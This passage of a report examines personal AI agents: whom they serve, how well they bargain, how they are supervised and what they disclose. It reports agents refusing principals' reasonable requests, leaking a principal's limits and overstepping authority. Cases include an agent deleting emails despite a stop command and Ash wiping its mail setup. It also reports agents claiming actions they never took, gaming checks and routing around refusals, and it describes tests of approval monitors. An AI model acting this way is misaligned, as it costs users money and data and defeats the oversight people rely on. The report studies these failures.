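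Adding "under $200" to the request also helped, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who wants a cheap flight would therefore probably do better to name a price as well as asking for the cheapest. Hiding information may not be the only remedy, since GPT-5-nano looked up Alex's finances in 87% of trials but barely used them.

Priyanshu and colleagues call the effect "adversarial delegation", which is a little strong, since no seller paid the agent and nobody told it to favour expensive tickets. In the clearest failure, the agent did not follow a request for the cheapest flight, which is a problem of obedience. It becomes a problem of loyalty once the provider takes a percentage of each sale, because the provider then profits from a tendency it never designed and has little financial reason to remove it.

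The users were also invented, and each was either clearly rich or clearly poor. Each trial was a single request, and the agent had neutral instructions with no warning against profiling. A commercial product could do better or worse.

### Bargaining against another party

When an agent sells Ana's car, it deals with a buyer whose interests oppose hers and who may be pleasant, insistent or dishonest. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, trace many failures to a habit of helping whoever the model is talking to. That habit suits a chatbot, whose user is the only person in the conversation. In their example, a seller asks $15,000 for a car but would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks the agent for the lowest price she would take, it reveals the $12,000 figure.

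An agent can also be too guarded. Of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested, nine harmed the principal in fewer than 20% of cases, but three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing the principal's own reasonable requests. Such an agent might refuse to summarise Ana's notes about her own car. Giving the models a list of loyalty rules reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test agents on five duties that the law imposes on human agents: loyalty, keeping within authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Each agent negotiates for a simulated principal over something like a refund, a hospital bill or the sale of a bicycle. The test's 1,764 scenarios combine 252 situations with seven tactics used against the agent, such as false urgency and claims that an offer is final.

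The principal sets a limit that the agent must never go below, and a higher threshold above which it may accept an offer without asking. The agent must ask about any offer between the two. It must keep the limit secret, along with sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, and weaknesses, such as a deadline or the lack of another buyer. It needs permission to share some documents. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens the limit halfway through.

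A program with fixed rules negotiates for the other side. It concedes gradually, but if the agent reveals the principal's limit, it offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions. Liu can therefore measure how much value the principal loses through the disclosure. The score for a deal is (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best value a faithful agent could have reached, so a deal at the limit scores 0 and a deal worth v* scores 1.

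To count as a "faithful success", an agent must reach a deal within the principal's limits if one is possible, walk away if none is, and breach no duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 models achieved this in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A simple rule-based agent achieved it in 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the test labels sensitive documents. Across all the models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach, compared with 18% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

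The models usually respected the principal's limit but often disclosed it. They accepted a deal below the limit in 1% to 26% of scenarios and disclosed it in 2% to 80%. In one case, the best model in the study was negotiating with an internet company that had offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and the company gave her $145. When Liu made the rule-based agent state its limit in one sentence, its average score fell from 0.70 to zero. A principal whose limit has been disclosed sees a deal she had said she would accept, with no sign that more was available. The section on confidentiality covers leaks more generally.

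Liu tested some remedies on one small model. Code meant to block unauthorised acceptances stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't check the agent's messages, so it had no effect on disclosures. Li and Shi's loyalty rules reduced breaches but cut the share of scenarios that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

A principal using a commercial agent may not see exactly these losses. Liu tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept low. The opponent was also harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

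An agent may bargain poorly because it didn't try or because it tried and failed. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* distinguishes the two by scoring both the outcome and how often the agent acted as a sensible negotiator would have at each step. In the buying tasks, GPT-4.1 was negligent 95% of the time, meaning it neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash took sensible steps but still got bad prices in roughly 90% of tasks, so their main problem was competence. Telling GPT-5.4 to advocate for its user raised its buying score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

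### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real people's belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week, and could not consult their principals.

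Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Without random assignment, people with better things to sell might have ended up with better agents. People exchanged goods only according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one of those deals, a man bought the same snowboard he already owned.

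In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average item cost about $20, so each difference is roughly an eighth of the price. Some individual differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

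Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being even. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but chance could explain the difference.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The ratings support this, but a third result is less clear. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. With so few people, that could be chance, or it could mean that people can tell the difference about three times in five. These people could also compare all four outcomes, while an ordinary customer sees only one deal.

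The experiment is better evidence about competence than about loyalty. Haiku was worse at bargaining, but both models came from the same provider, and nothing suggests that Haiku favoured the other side. Instructions didn't make up for Haiku's weaker bargaining, since people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The result still bears on disloyalty, because a principal who can't tell that she lost an eighth of the price to poor bargaining probably couldn't tell if she lost it to a hidden commission.

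The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading with colleagues. They had $100 of someone else's money to spend and may have been feeling generous. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. People selling a car to a stranger would presumably examine the deal more closely and face harder bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees traded books, found that agents can also fail because they don't know enough about what their principals want. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking of books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and this lack of knowledge was the main reason the market fell short. An agent that could read its principal's mail would learn more about her tastes, but it would also learn what she can afford, which is the information that Alex's agents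 misused.

### A legal duty on providers

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must by law put another person's interests first. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) points out that companies selling AI services generally don't take on this role in their consumer terms. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a law that would impose it on both the company that trained the model and the one that offers the agent, especially in areas such as finance and health. Both would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest.

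Their main example is Alexa for Shopping, an agent that Amazon launched in May 2026. It uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon sells its own products and takes money from advertisers, and it doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs those interests against theirs. The argument rests on Amazon's incentives, not on evidence that the agent steers customers. An outsider would struggle to get such evidence.

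Genasci Smith and colleagues also explain why existing American law does not fill the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, but a biased recommendation needn't involve any false claim. State laws tend to cover decisions in listed fields such as jobs and housing, so a commission on a hotel room falls outside them. Requiring disclosure wouldn't be enough either, because the customer may never see the options the agent passed over.

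A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would create a version of this duty. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a draft in June and said in a summary that agents would "act with a duty of loyalty to their user". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported in July that the draft had become bill 5051. Providers would register with the FTC, and their agents could not benefit themselves at the user's expense. In return, the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would require large platforms to admit a user's chosen agent "on the same terms as a user". That would largely settle the question the Ninth Circuit avoided in Amazon's case against Perplexity. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, "large" means at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, and some of the privacy and security arrangements the scheme depends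 on don't exist yet.

### Who pays for a free agent

If an agent is free to its users, as Muse mostly is, someone else has to pay for it. Advertising and commissions usually fund free services, and Forkast reports resistance to a strict duty of loyalty from platforms that earn money by sending customers to sellers. Without that income, providers would have to charge users, and people who couldn't afford the fee would get a weaker agent or none. Project Deal gives some idea of how much users lose by having a weaker agent. A skilled agent that slightly favours certain sellers might leave a poor user better off than a perfectly loyal one that bargains badly.

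The reply is that the user of a "free" agent pays anyway. If a commission leads the agent to pick a flight that costs $100 more, she has paid $100 for the agent, but she doesn't know it and so can't compare that with the price of a subscription. The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose also doesn't rule out every commission, because it targets undisclosed conflicts of interest. A provider could collect the same flat fee from every seller, so that it gained nothing by ranking one above another, or it could show a labelled advertisement next to the recommendations without changing the ranking.

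This reply works well against hidden steering but less well for the bill's rules on data, which go further. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, the draft bars providers from selling what an agent learns while working for a user, or using it for advertising or profiling. That would remove a source of income, and providers would probably cut back some free agents or start charging for them. Meta already keeps Muse's conversations out of its advertising systems, so a free agent can launch without that income, but Meta can afford to lose money on a product for longer than most companies. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs. That is encouraging, though people who volunteer for an AI experiment at an AI company are likely to be keener on agents than most.

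A duty of loyalty also needs a way to catch breaches. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* suggests independent audits and simulations, and the experiment with the 32 Alexes is close to such an audit. An auditor could send the same request on behalf of invented rich and poor users, or of shoppers choosing between sellers that do and don't pay the provider, and compare the results. Greenwood wants providers to make measurable promises in their contracts. A provider might promise, for example, that a user's wealth will not change the ranking unless she asks it to. An audit could show that the provider had broken this promise in general, but not whether Ana had overpaid for her ticket.

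Loyalty to the principal also needs limits, because the agent's actions affect other people. *AI agent agency* warns that an agent with undivided loyalty could become an "AI henchman", which would require overriding its makers' and hosts' safeguards. Loyalty can also do milder harm, even when nobody behaves badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing something, such as the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Poor coordination explains part of this, since some teams stalled as they grew, but some agents also overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

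Ana's agent can be loyal to her and still treat Tom decently. It may press for the evening that suits her best, as she might herself, without inventing an illness to get it.

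## Oversight: what people hand over and how they supervise it

Even a loyal agent makes mistakes, and the principal usually has to catch them. Agency law gives her the right to control her agent, and oversight is her practical ability to do so. To have it, she must know that the agent has acted or is about to act, and understand what the act will do. She must be able to judge whether it is what she wants, which often requires knowing the alternatives. She must also be able to stop or undo it before it does harm.

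In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, saw her agent deleting emails without permission but couldn't stop it in time. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. When OpenClaw started deleting emails, Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

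Her rule was only text in the model's input. If the harness had not given the model a tool for deleting mail, losing the rule would have done no damage.

### How the usual controls measure up

An approval prompt lets the principal refuse an act before the agent carries it out. Whether she understands the act depends on the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 reports the user had switched the prompts off. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A personal agent's prompt could have the same flaw if it read "Update calendar event?" and didn't mention that the update will email all twelve guests.

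Refusing a prompt may not stop the agent from trying, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a refusal. That is helpful if Ana refuses an email to Tom because she objects to using email. If she refuses because she doesn't want to move the dinner at all, she won't want the agent to text him instead.

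A draft awaiting sign-off is easier to understand, because Ana sees the exact message Tom will get and can change it. But it is harder for her to judge, because the draft proposes Saturday without showing whether the agent considered Sunday or which of Tom's old emails it relied on.

Spending limits cap a principal's loss even when she isn't watching the agent. But they don't alert her that anything happened, and they don't restrict acts that cost no money. For example, a spending limit would not have stopped Muse from giving out Matt Robb's address when it sold his keyboard.

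The principal has to open an activity log to learn what the agent did, and by then the log can help her undo actions but not prevent them. She should also know whether the log comes from the harness or the model, because a harness log lists the tools that actually ran, whereas a model's summary may be wrong about what the model did.

Revocation, or withdrawing an agent's access to an account, stops the agent from taking further actions through that account, but doesn't recall messages it has sent or restore files it has deleted. Revocation can also leave a job half done, for instance if Ana disconnects her agent after it has cancelled her table for Thursday but before it has requested one for Saturday.

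Ana could cover most of the conditions by combining these controls, but nearly all the controls need her attention. How much attention she can spare depends on how much she hands over.

### What people want to delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each participant one random task from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. For the main question, participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

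Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest average scores. Learning, household tasks and personal finance came next, all above 2. Work, physical health and creative tasks averaged just below 2, and mental health was lowest at 1.51. People chose to hand over the entire task in only 15% of answers, and none of it in only 16%. They were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, with 17% wanting to delegate all of it and 19% none of it.

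Wheeler and colleagues then looked for what predicted these answers, holding the other measured factors constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for that task (0.16 points) or expected it to save them money (0.07 per point). They wanted to delegate less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling.

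Privacy made almost no difference by this measure. People worried about it most in mental health and finance, but after adjusting for trust and the other factors, an extra point of worry changed the answer by 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that people ignore privacy, because someone who distrusts an agent that might leak her data already has a low trust score, and some of the effect of privacy may therefore be counted as an effect of trust. The privacy questions were also about the respondent's own data. The closest question to the situation of people like Tom was how much the task affected the wellbeing of people the respondent cared about, and those answers predicted nothing either.

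Expecting extra expense didn't clearly deter people, but they weren't willing to pay much. The median amount was $10 for a one-off service or $5 a month, and around three in ten answers were zero. Travel, the area people most wanted to hand over, had a median of only $3 a month. These low amounts weaken the case for funding loyal agents through subscriptions. The survey also asked whether the agent would serve its provider's business goals rather than the user's needs, but Wheeler and colleagues report no result for that question, so it is unclear how much doubts about loyalty hold people back.

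In their own words, people who were open to some delegation often asked for a mixture of help and delegation. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% wanted the AI to help or work alongside them, 48% wanted it to carry out the task, and 26% wanted both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call the general preference "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does the work and the person keeps the important decisions. That fits many of the answers, but only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override anything. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so people may have taken their final say for granted. Or they may not have thought about supervision, which is easy to overlook when the agent is imaginary and makes no mistakes.

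Most respondents also liked AI and considered themselves knowledgeable about it. People who know less might delegate less, or might supervise less well.

### What goes wrong and what users do about it

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied complaints from people who had used real agents. They gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums, and looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. After reading a sample and sorting the failures into 23 categories, they had a language model classify the rest. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. About 95% of its classifications matched human labels, but it missed roughly a third of the failures.

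| Class of failure | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Does work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should (3.6%) |
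| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Single category: passes the check but misses the point |

Of users' complaints, 4.2% were about agents that took a serious step without asking, more than three times the share about agents that asked too much (1.2%). Mittal and colleagues warn against reading these shares as rates at which the problems occur. People post about what annoys them, and many of the forums are for programmers. Programmers may be more likely to notice a wasteful agent, because they get a bill when it runs all night, while someone whose agent spent an hour looking for a restaurant might never find out.

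Mittal and colleagues showed 73 regular users of agents five short scenarios each to learn what they had experienced. Of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence, 15 had seen it happen. Only one of the 14 asked about agents that expose information had seen that. The ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to the ranking by experience. People also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, so the single case of exposed information could mean that exposure is rare or that people seldom find out about it.

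Users tended to change an agent's permissions after it overstepped its limits, and started checking by hand after it misreported its work. One participant threw away everything the agent had done outside the task, redid the intended fix and from then on read the actual changes instead of the agent's summary. The same person rated the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again.

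The most common remedy overall, at 36%, was to rewrite the instructions. This is quick, but Yue's instruction failed even though it was perfectly clear. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, which is more work and often safer. Instructions may be getting more reliable, since failures to follow them fell from 31% to 21% of complaints over the 18 months.

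### The cost of checking

Reading the actual changes is a good habit, but it takes time. The difficulty follows from four premises:

1. The agent gets some acts wrong, and nothing marks the wrong ones in advance.
2. Checking an act takes the principal's time, and she still misses some errors.
3. If she doesn't check an act, she learns of an error only when it causes trouble, and perhaps not even then.
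4. The agent is worth having only if it saves her more than the checking and the remaining errors cost her.

Suppose Ana's agent takes 40 actions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. She spends 20 seconds on each check and catches 70% of the errors in the actions she checks. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off between time spent checking and errors caught.

The agent makes 0.8 errors a day, or 24 in a 30-day month. If Ana checks everything, she spends 13 minutes and 20 seconds a day, or 6 hours and 40 minutes a month. She catches about 17 of the errors and misses about 7, so she spends 24 minutes checking for each error she catches. That is worthwhile for a payment to the wrong person but not for a newsletter in the wrong folder. If she could do the average task herself in under 20 seconds, she would be better off without the agent.

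If she checks ten actions a day at random, she spends only 3 minutes and 20 seconds, but she catches about 4 errors a month and misses about 20. Each missed error still takes 24 minutes of her time. When she checks fewer actions at random, the share of errors she misses rises in proportion to the checking time she saves.

Ana's problem assumes that she can't tell in advance which acts deserve a check, and that she must do all the checking herself. Either assumption may be wrong, but the first question is whether anyone really catches 70%.

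### What people do with approval prompts

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which for a long time asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

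Even careful reviewers can have an approval rate that high. If 98% of an agent's actions are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks. According to the programmer Simon Willison, one prompt in each session was "swapped for a clearly dangerous command". The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. Their rate fell as they saw more prompts, to about 5% after 50 prompts, according to 9to5Mac. An automated check called auto mode stopped 89%.

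The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that auto mode had missed. In this setting, human review added almost nothing to auto mode, since requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

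Anthropic makes the product and benefits when its users interrupt it less. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own files, where people probably take more care. Data from real sessions do point the same way. Anthropic rated how much harm the agent's actions could do in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

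It is also unclear how well the result applies to personal agents. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous for anyone, so software can learn to recognise it. Moving dinner to Saturday is only wrong if Tom has already moved it twice and would mind, which Ana knows but a general safety check has no way to detect. She might realistically catch 70% of such errors, provided she reads the prompts. If she caught only 13.6% and still spent 20 seconds on each check, she would spend about two hours checking for every error she caught.

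Many people stop reading approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents and found that they tended to approve more and scrutinise less over time. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. The reviewers' comments suggested that habit explained the shift better than trust the agents had earned. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against treating repeated approval as a preference, since people may approve because they are tired or in a hurry.

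Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. Still, a person can tell from a whole plan what the agent is trying to do, which is hard to tell from a single command.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight has more basic problems than boredom. A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, which produces plans, tool requests and results faster than she can read them. She falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and is more likely to accept a suggestion if she sees it before forming her own view. She also does less of the underlying work, so she loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes.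 In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge used the term "irony of automation" for a similar effect, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing system as it does more by itself.

After six months with an agent that arranges her diary, Ana may no longer remember what she has planned for the week. If her sister's Saturday visit isn't in the calendar and the agent proposes a dinner that evening, she would approve it, though she once would have noticed the conflict.

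Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision could also affect how agents learn to behave. Companies often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If a tired person approves whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, even if nobody intends it to, and these are even easier to approve without thinking.

The Claude Code experiment and research on automation give good support to the claim that attention fades. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker and relies more on people's own reports and on studies of other tasks, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

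One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but there are some signs of adaptation. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. They may have learned to notice it, or people may only know they have experienced a failure when it is easy to notice.

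Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that an explanation can be wrong and can lead people to accept a bad suggestion. Still others think better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that training on human preferences depends on the same unreliable approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. "Action gating" makes the agent stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, perhaps with several options to choose from. In "batch review", the agent finishes a unit of work before presenting it all at once. People can also write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate staff or plant known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Ana has nobody to take over from her, but her agent could still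 show her one list each evening instead of 40 separate prompts. She might not enjoy this, since the researchers concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

### Counting supervision as a cost

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, also treat supervision as a burden, but they want agents to need less of it. They describe four levels of delegation. At L0, the person remains involved in the work and the decisions, and the agent helps with fragments. At L1, the agent carries out longer tasks while the person steers. At L2, the agent makes routine decisions and the person steps in at a few checkpoints. At L3, the agent runs a whole area by itself and the person audits the results. The person can use different levels for different areas and withdraw the delegation at any level. Wu and colleagues place Muse, dots and Grok Bot between L1 and L2.

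To measure progress, they propose the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

U is the net value the agent delivers, P is the burden of supervising it, and λ is a positive weight on that burden. U equals tanh((V − C)/s), where V is the value to the user, C is the cost of running the agent and s is a scale suited to the task. The tanh function keeps U between −1 and 1. P is the human work of supervising the agent divided by the human work of doing the task without it, so if P is above 1, the agent creates more work than it replaces. The suggested measure of human work is a weighted sum of how often the person intervenes, how long they supervise, how hard their decisions are and how much they have to audit.

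Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ana would need 40 minutes a day to do everything herself and that only time counts towards the burden, P. Checking every action takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds, so P is 0.33. If U is 0.6 and the weight λ is 0.5, the agent scores 0.43. If she checks nothing, P is zero but more errors get through, so suppose U falls to 0.5. The agent then scores 0.5, which is better than when she checks everything. With λ at 0.2, however, checking everything scores higher, at 0.53. The index therefore can't determine how much Ana should supervise until somebody chooses λ.

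The score accounts for the work an agent creates as well as the work it finishes, which people often ignore. A provider that shifted the checking onto its users would get a lower score. But an agent could still score well if nobody noticed its mistakes, because its users would be satisfied and supervise it little. This could easily happen, as people in Project Deal rated their deals as fair whichever model had bargained for them. To be accurate, the score would need a measurement of V that includes errors the user never saw. V also counts only value to the user, so trouble for Tom doesn't lower it unless Ana minds.

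The two papers agree that current agents ask too much of people but disagree about what happens when people do less. Bainbridge's argument implies that a person at L2, who steps in rarely and at the moments that matter most, will be badly prepared for them. Wu and colleagues rely on technical safeguards, such as limited access and the ability to roll back changes, and on insurance for the remaining losses, though they accept that money can't reverse every harm.

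### Approving by risk instead of approving everything

A middle course is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action is risky or hard to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking each request green, yellow or red according to how easily the user could reverse the action, and making the agent pause if the user doesn't answer. The agent still can't tell which actions are wrong, but it may be able to tell which are worth checking because they would do lasting damage if they were wrong.

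Suppose six of the 40 daily actions are hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a payment, and the agent also gets 2% of these wrong. Because Ana sees so few prompts, she spends a full minute on each and catches 90% of the errors. These figures are also invented.

| | Approve everything | Approve only acts that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per day | 13 min 20 s | 6 min |
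| Missed errors per month, hard to undo | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Missed errors per month, easy to undo | 6.1 | 20.4 |

Ana misses far more errors in total, but fewer of the ones she can't fix. She saves 220 minutes a month on reviewing, so she still saves time overall if the 14 or so extra small errors take less than about 15 minutes each to fix. This result depends on her paying more attention when prompts are rarer, which seems likely, but the Claude Code experiment didn't test it. An automated check could handle some of the remaining 34 actions. Anthropic's advice also combines automated checks with human review, which 9to5Mac reports it still recommends for changes to live systems.

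The approach works only if the agent sorts its actions correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission that made sense in advance may not suit a later situation. Robb's "always allow" is an example. Several harmless steps can also add up to something the principal never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents can respect every permission and still go beyond the task. SmarterArticles describes tests by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. Sorting by type of action would miss some of these cases, so Ana would still need to look over the whole job now and then.

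Users also have limited say in which actions an agent can take without asking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer that users could barely control. Users would have more control if they could see and edit a list of what the reviewer lets through.

Undoing an action is also easier for some people than for others. Ana can move a dinner back to Thursday in a few seconds, so an agent that considers only her might rate the change green. But Tom may already have found someone else to drive his mother on Saturday.

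## Confidentiality: what the agent discloses

To move Ana's dinner, her agent only needs to tell Tom that Thursday no longer works. But the agent has also read the client's name, her boss's note about the call and much of her inbox, so for every message it writes, it has to choose which facts the recipient should have. A human assistant makes the same choice dozens of times a day, relying mostly on unwritten norms about who tells what to whom.

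### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out to describe that sense in the 2000s with her theory of contextual integrity, and researchers who study what AI systems disclose often start from it. The theory holds that an information flow is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. It doesn't sort facts into private and public. The same diagnosis may go from a patient to her doctor, and from the doctor to a specialist, but not to the patient's landlord.

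Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters. Three are people: the sender, the recipient and the subject, the person the information is about. The other two are the type of information and the terms of transmission, such as in confidence or because a law requires it. A change in any one of the five can turn a proper flow into a breach.

Suppose Ana is having a back operation on 2 March and will be off work for six weeks. Her agent uses the surgeon's letter in her mail to fill in a form for her employer's leave office. The same morning, a colleague asks whether Ana is around in March in the team chat, where the agent answers routine questions. The agent still has the letter in its input.

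| Parameter | Form for the leave office | Reply in the team chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, through her agent | Ana, through her agent |
| Recipient | The staff who handle leave | Eleven colleagues, and anyone who joins later |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Back operation, six weeks' recovery | Back operation, six weeks' recovery |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to decide on her leave | None, and anyone can search or copy it |

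The first flow is proper and the second isn't, though only the recipient and the terms differ. The agent can fix the reply by changing the type of information it shares. "Ana is away from 2 March to mid-April" answers the question and protects Ana by leaving out the operation. The agent shouldn't say she is on holiday, because she would have to keep up that lie for six weeks.

The leave office isn't entitled to everything either. If the surgeon's letter also lists an antidepressant, and the form requires only dates and a signature, the agent should copy out the dates rather than attach the letter. Attaching it is less work but discloses the antidepressant, a kind of mistake that appears again below.

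Contextual integrity works best where norms are long established. People know roughly what a doctor may repeat, but nobody has settled what an agent may do with a surgeon's letter when it also handles the team chat. The provider's role is unclear too. The letter passes through a model on the provider's computers, which might be like the post carrying it or like a stranger opening it. The theory helps Ana ask the right questions about that flow, but it can't supply a norm that people haven't formed yet.

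### Secrecy and security

Confidentiality is a duty to keep information among the people entitled to it. It differs from secrecy, which depends on how few people know. A dozen people at the hospital and the leave office may know about Ana's operation, so it is hardly a secret, but each of them still owes her confidentiality.

Security means keeping out people who have no right to get in. An agent can breach a confidence even when the system is secure, for example by using access Ana gave it to post the diagnosis in the team chat. Security can also fail without any breach of confidence, as when an account has a weak password for years but nobody tries it.

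An agent that confuses these ideas can behave oddly. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, then accidentally revealed that a secret existed. The researcher pressed Ash to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own mail setup after the researcher had twice approved doing so. The owner still found the email in the mailbox on the mail company's website. The next day, Ash published a post about the incident.

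Ash had treated secrecy as something to protect almost regardless of the consequences. The useful question was whether an outsider can expect an agent to hide a message from its own principal. A human assistant would probably have told the researcher not to send secrets to someone else's inbox.

### How a benchmark tests disclosure

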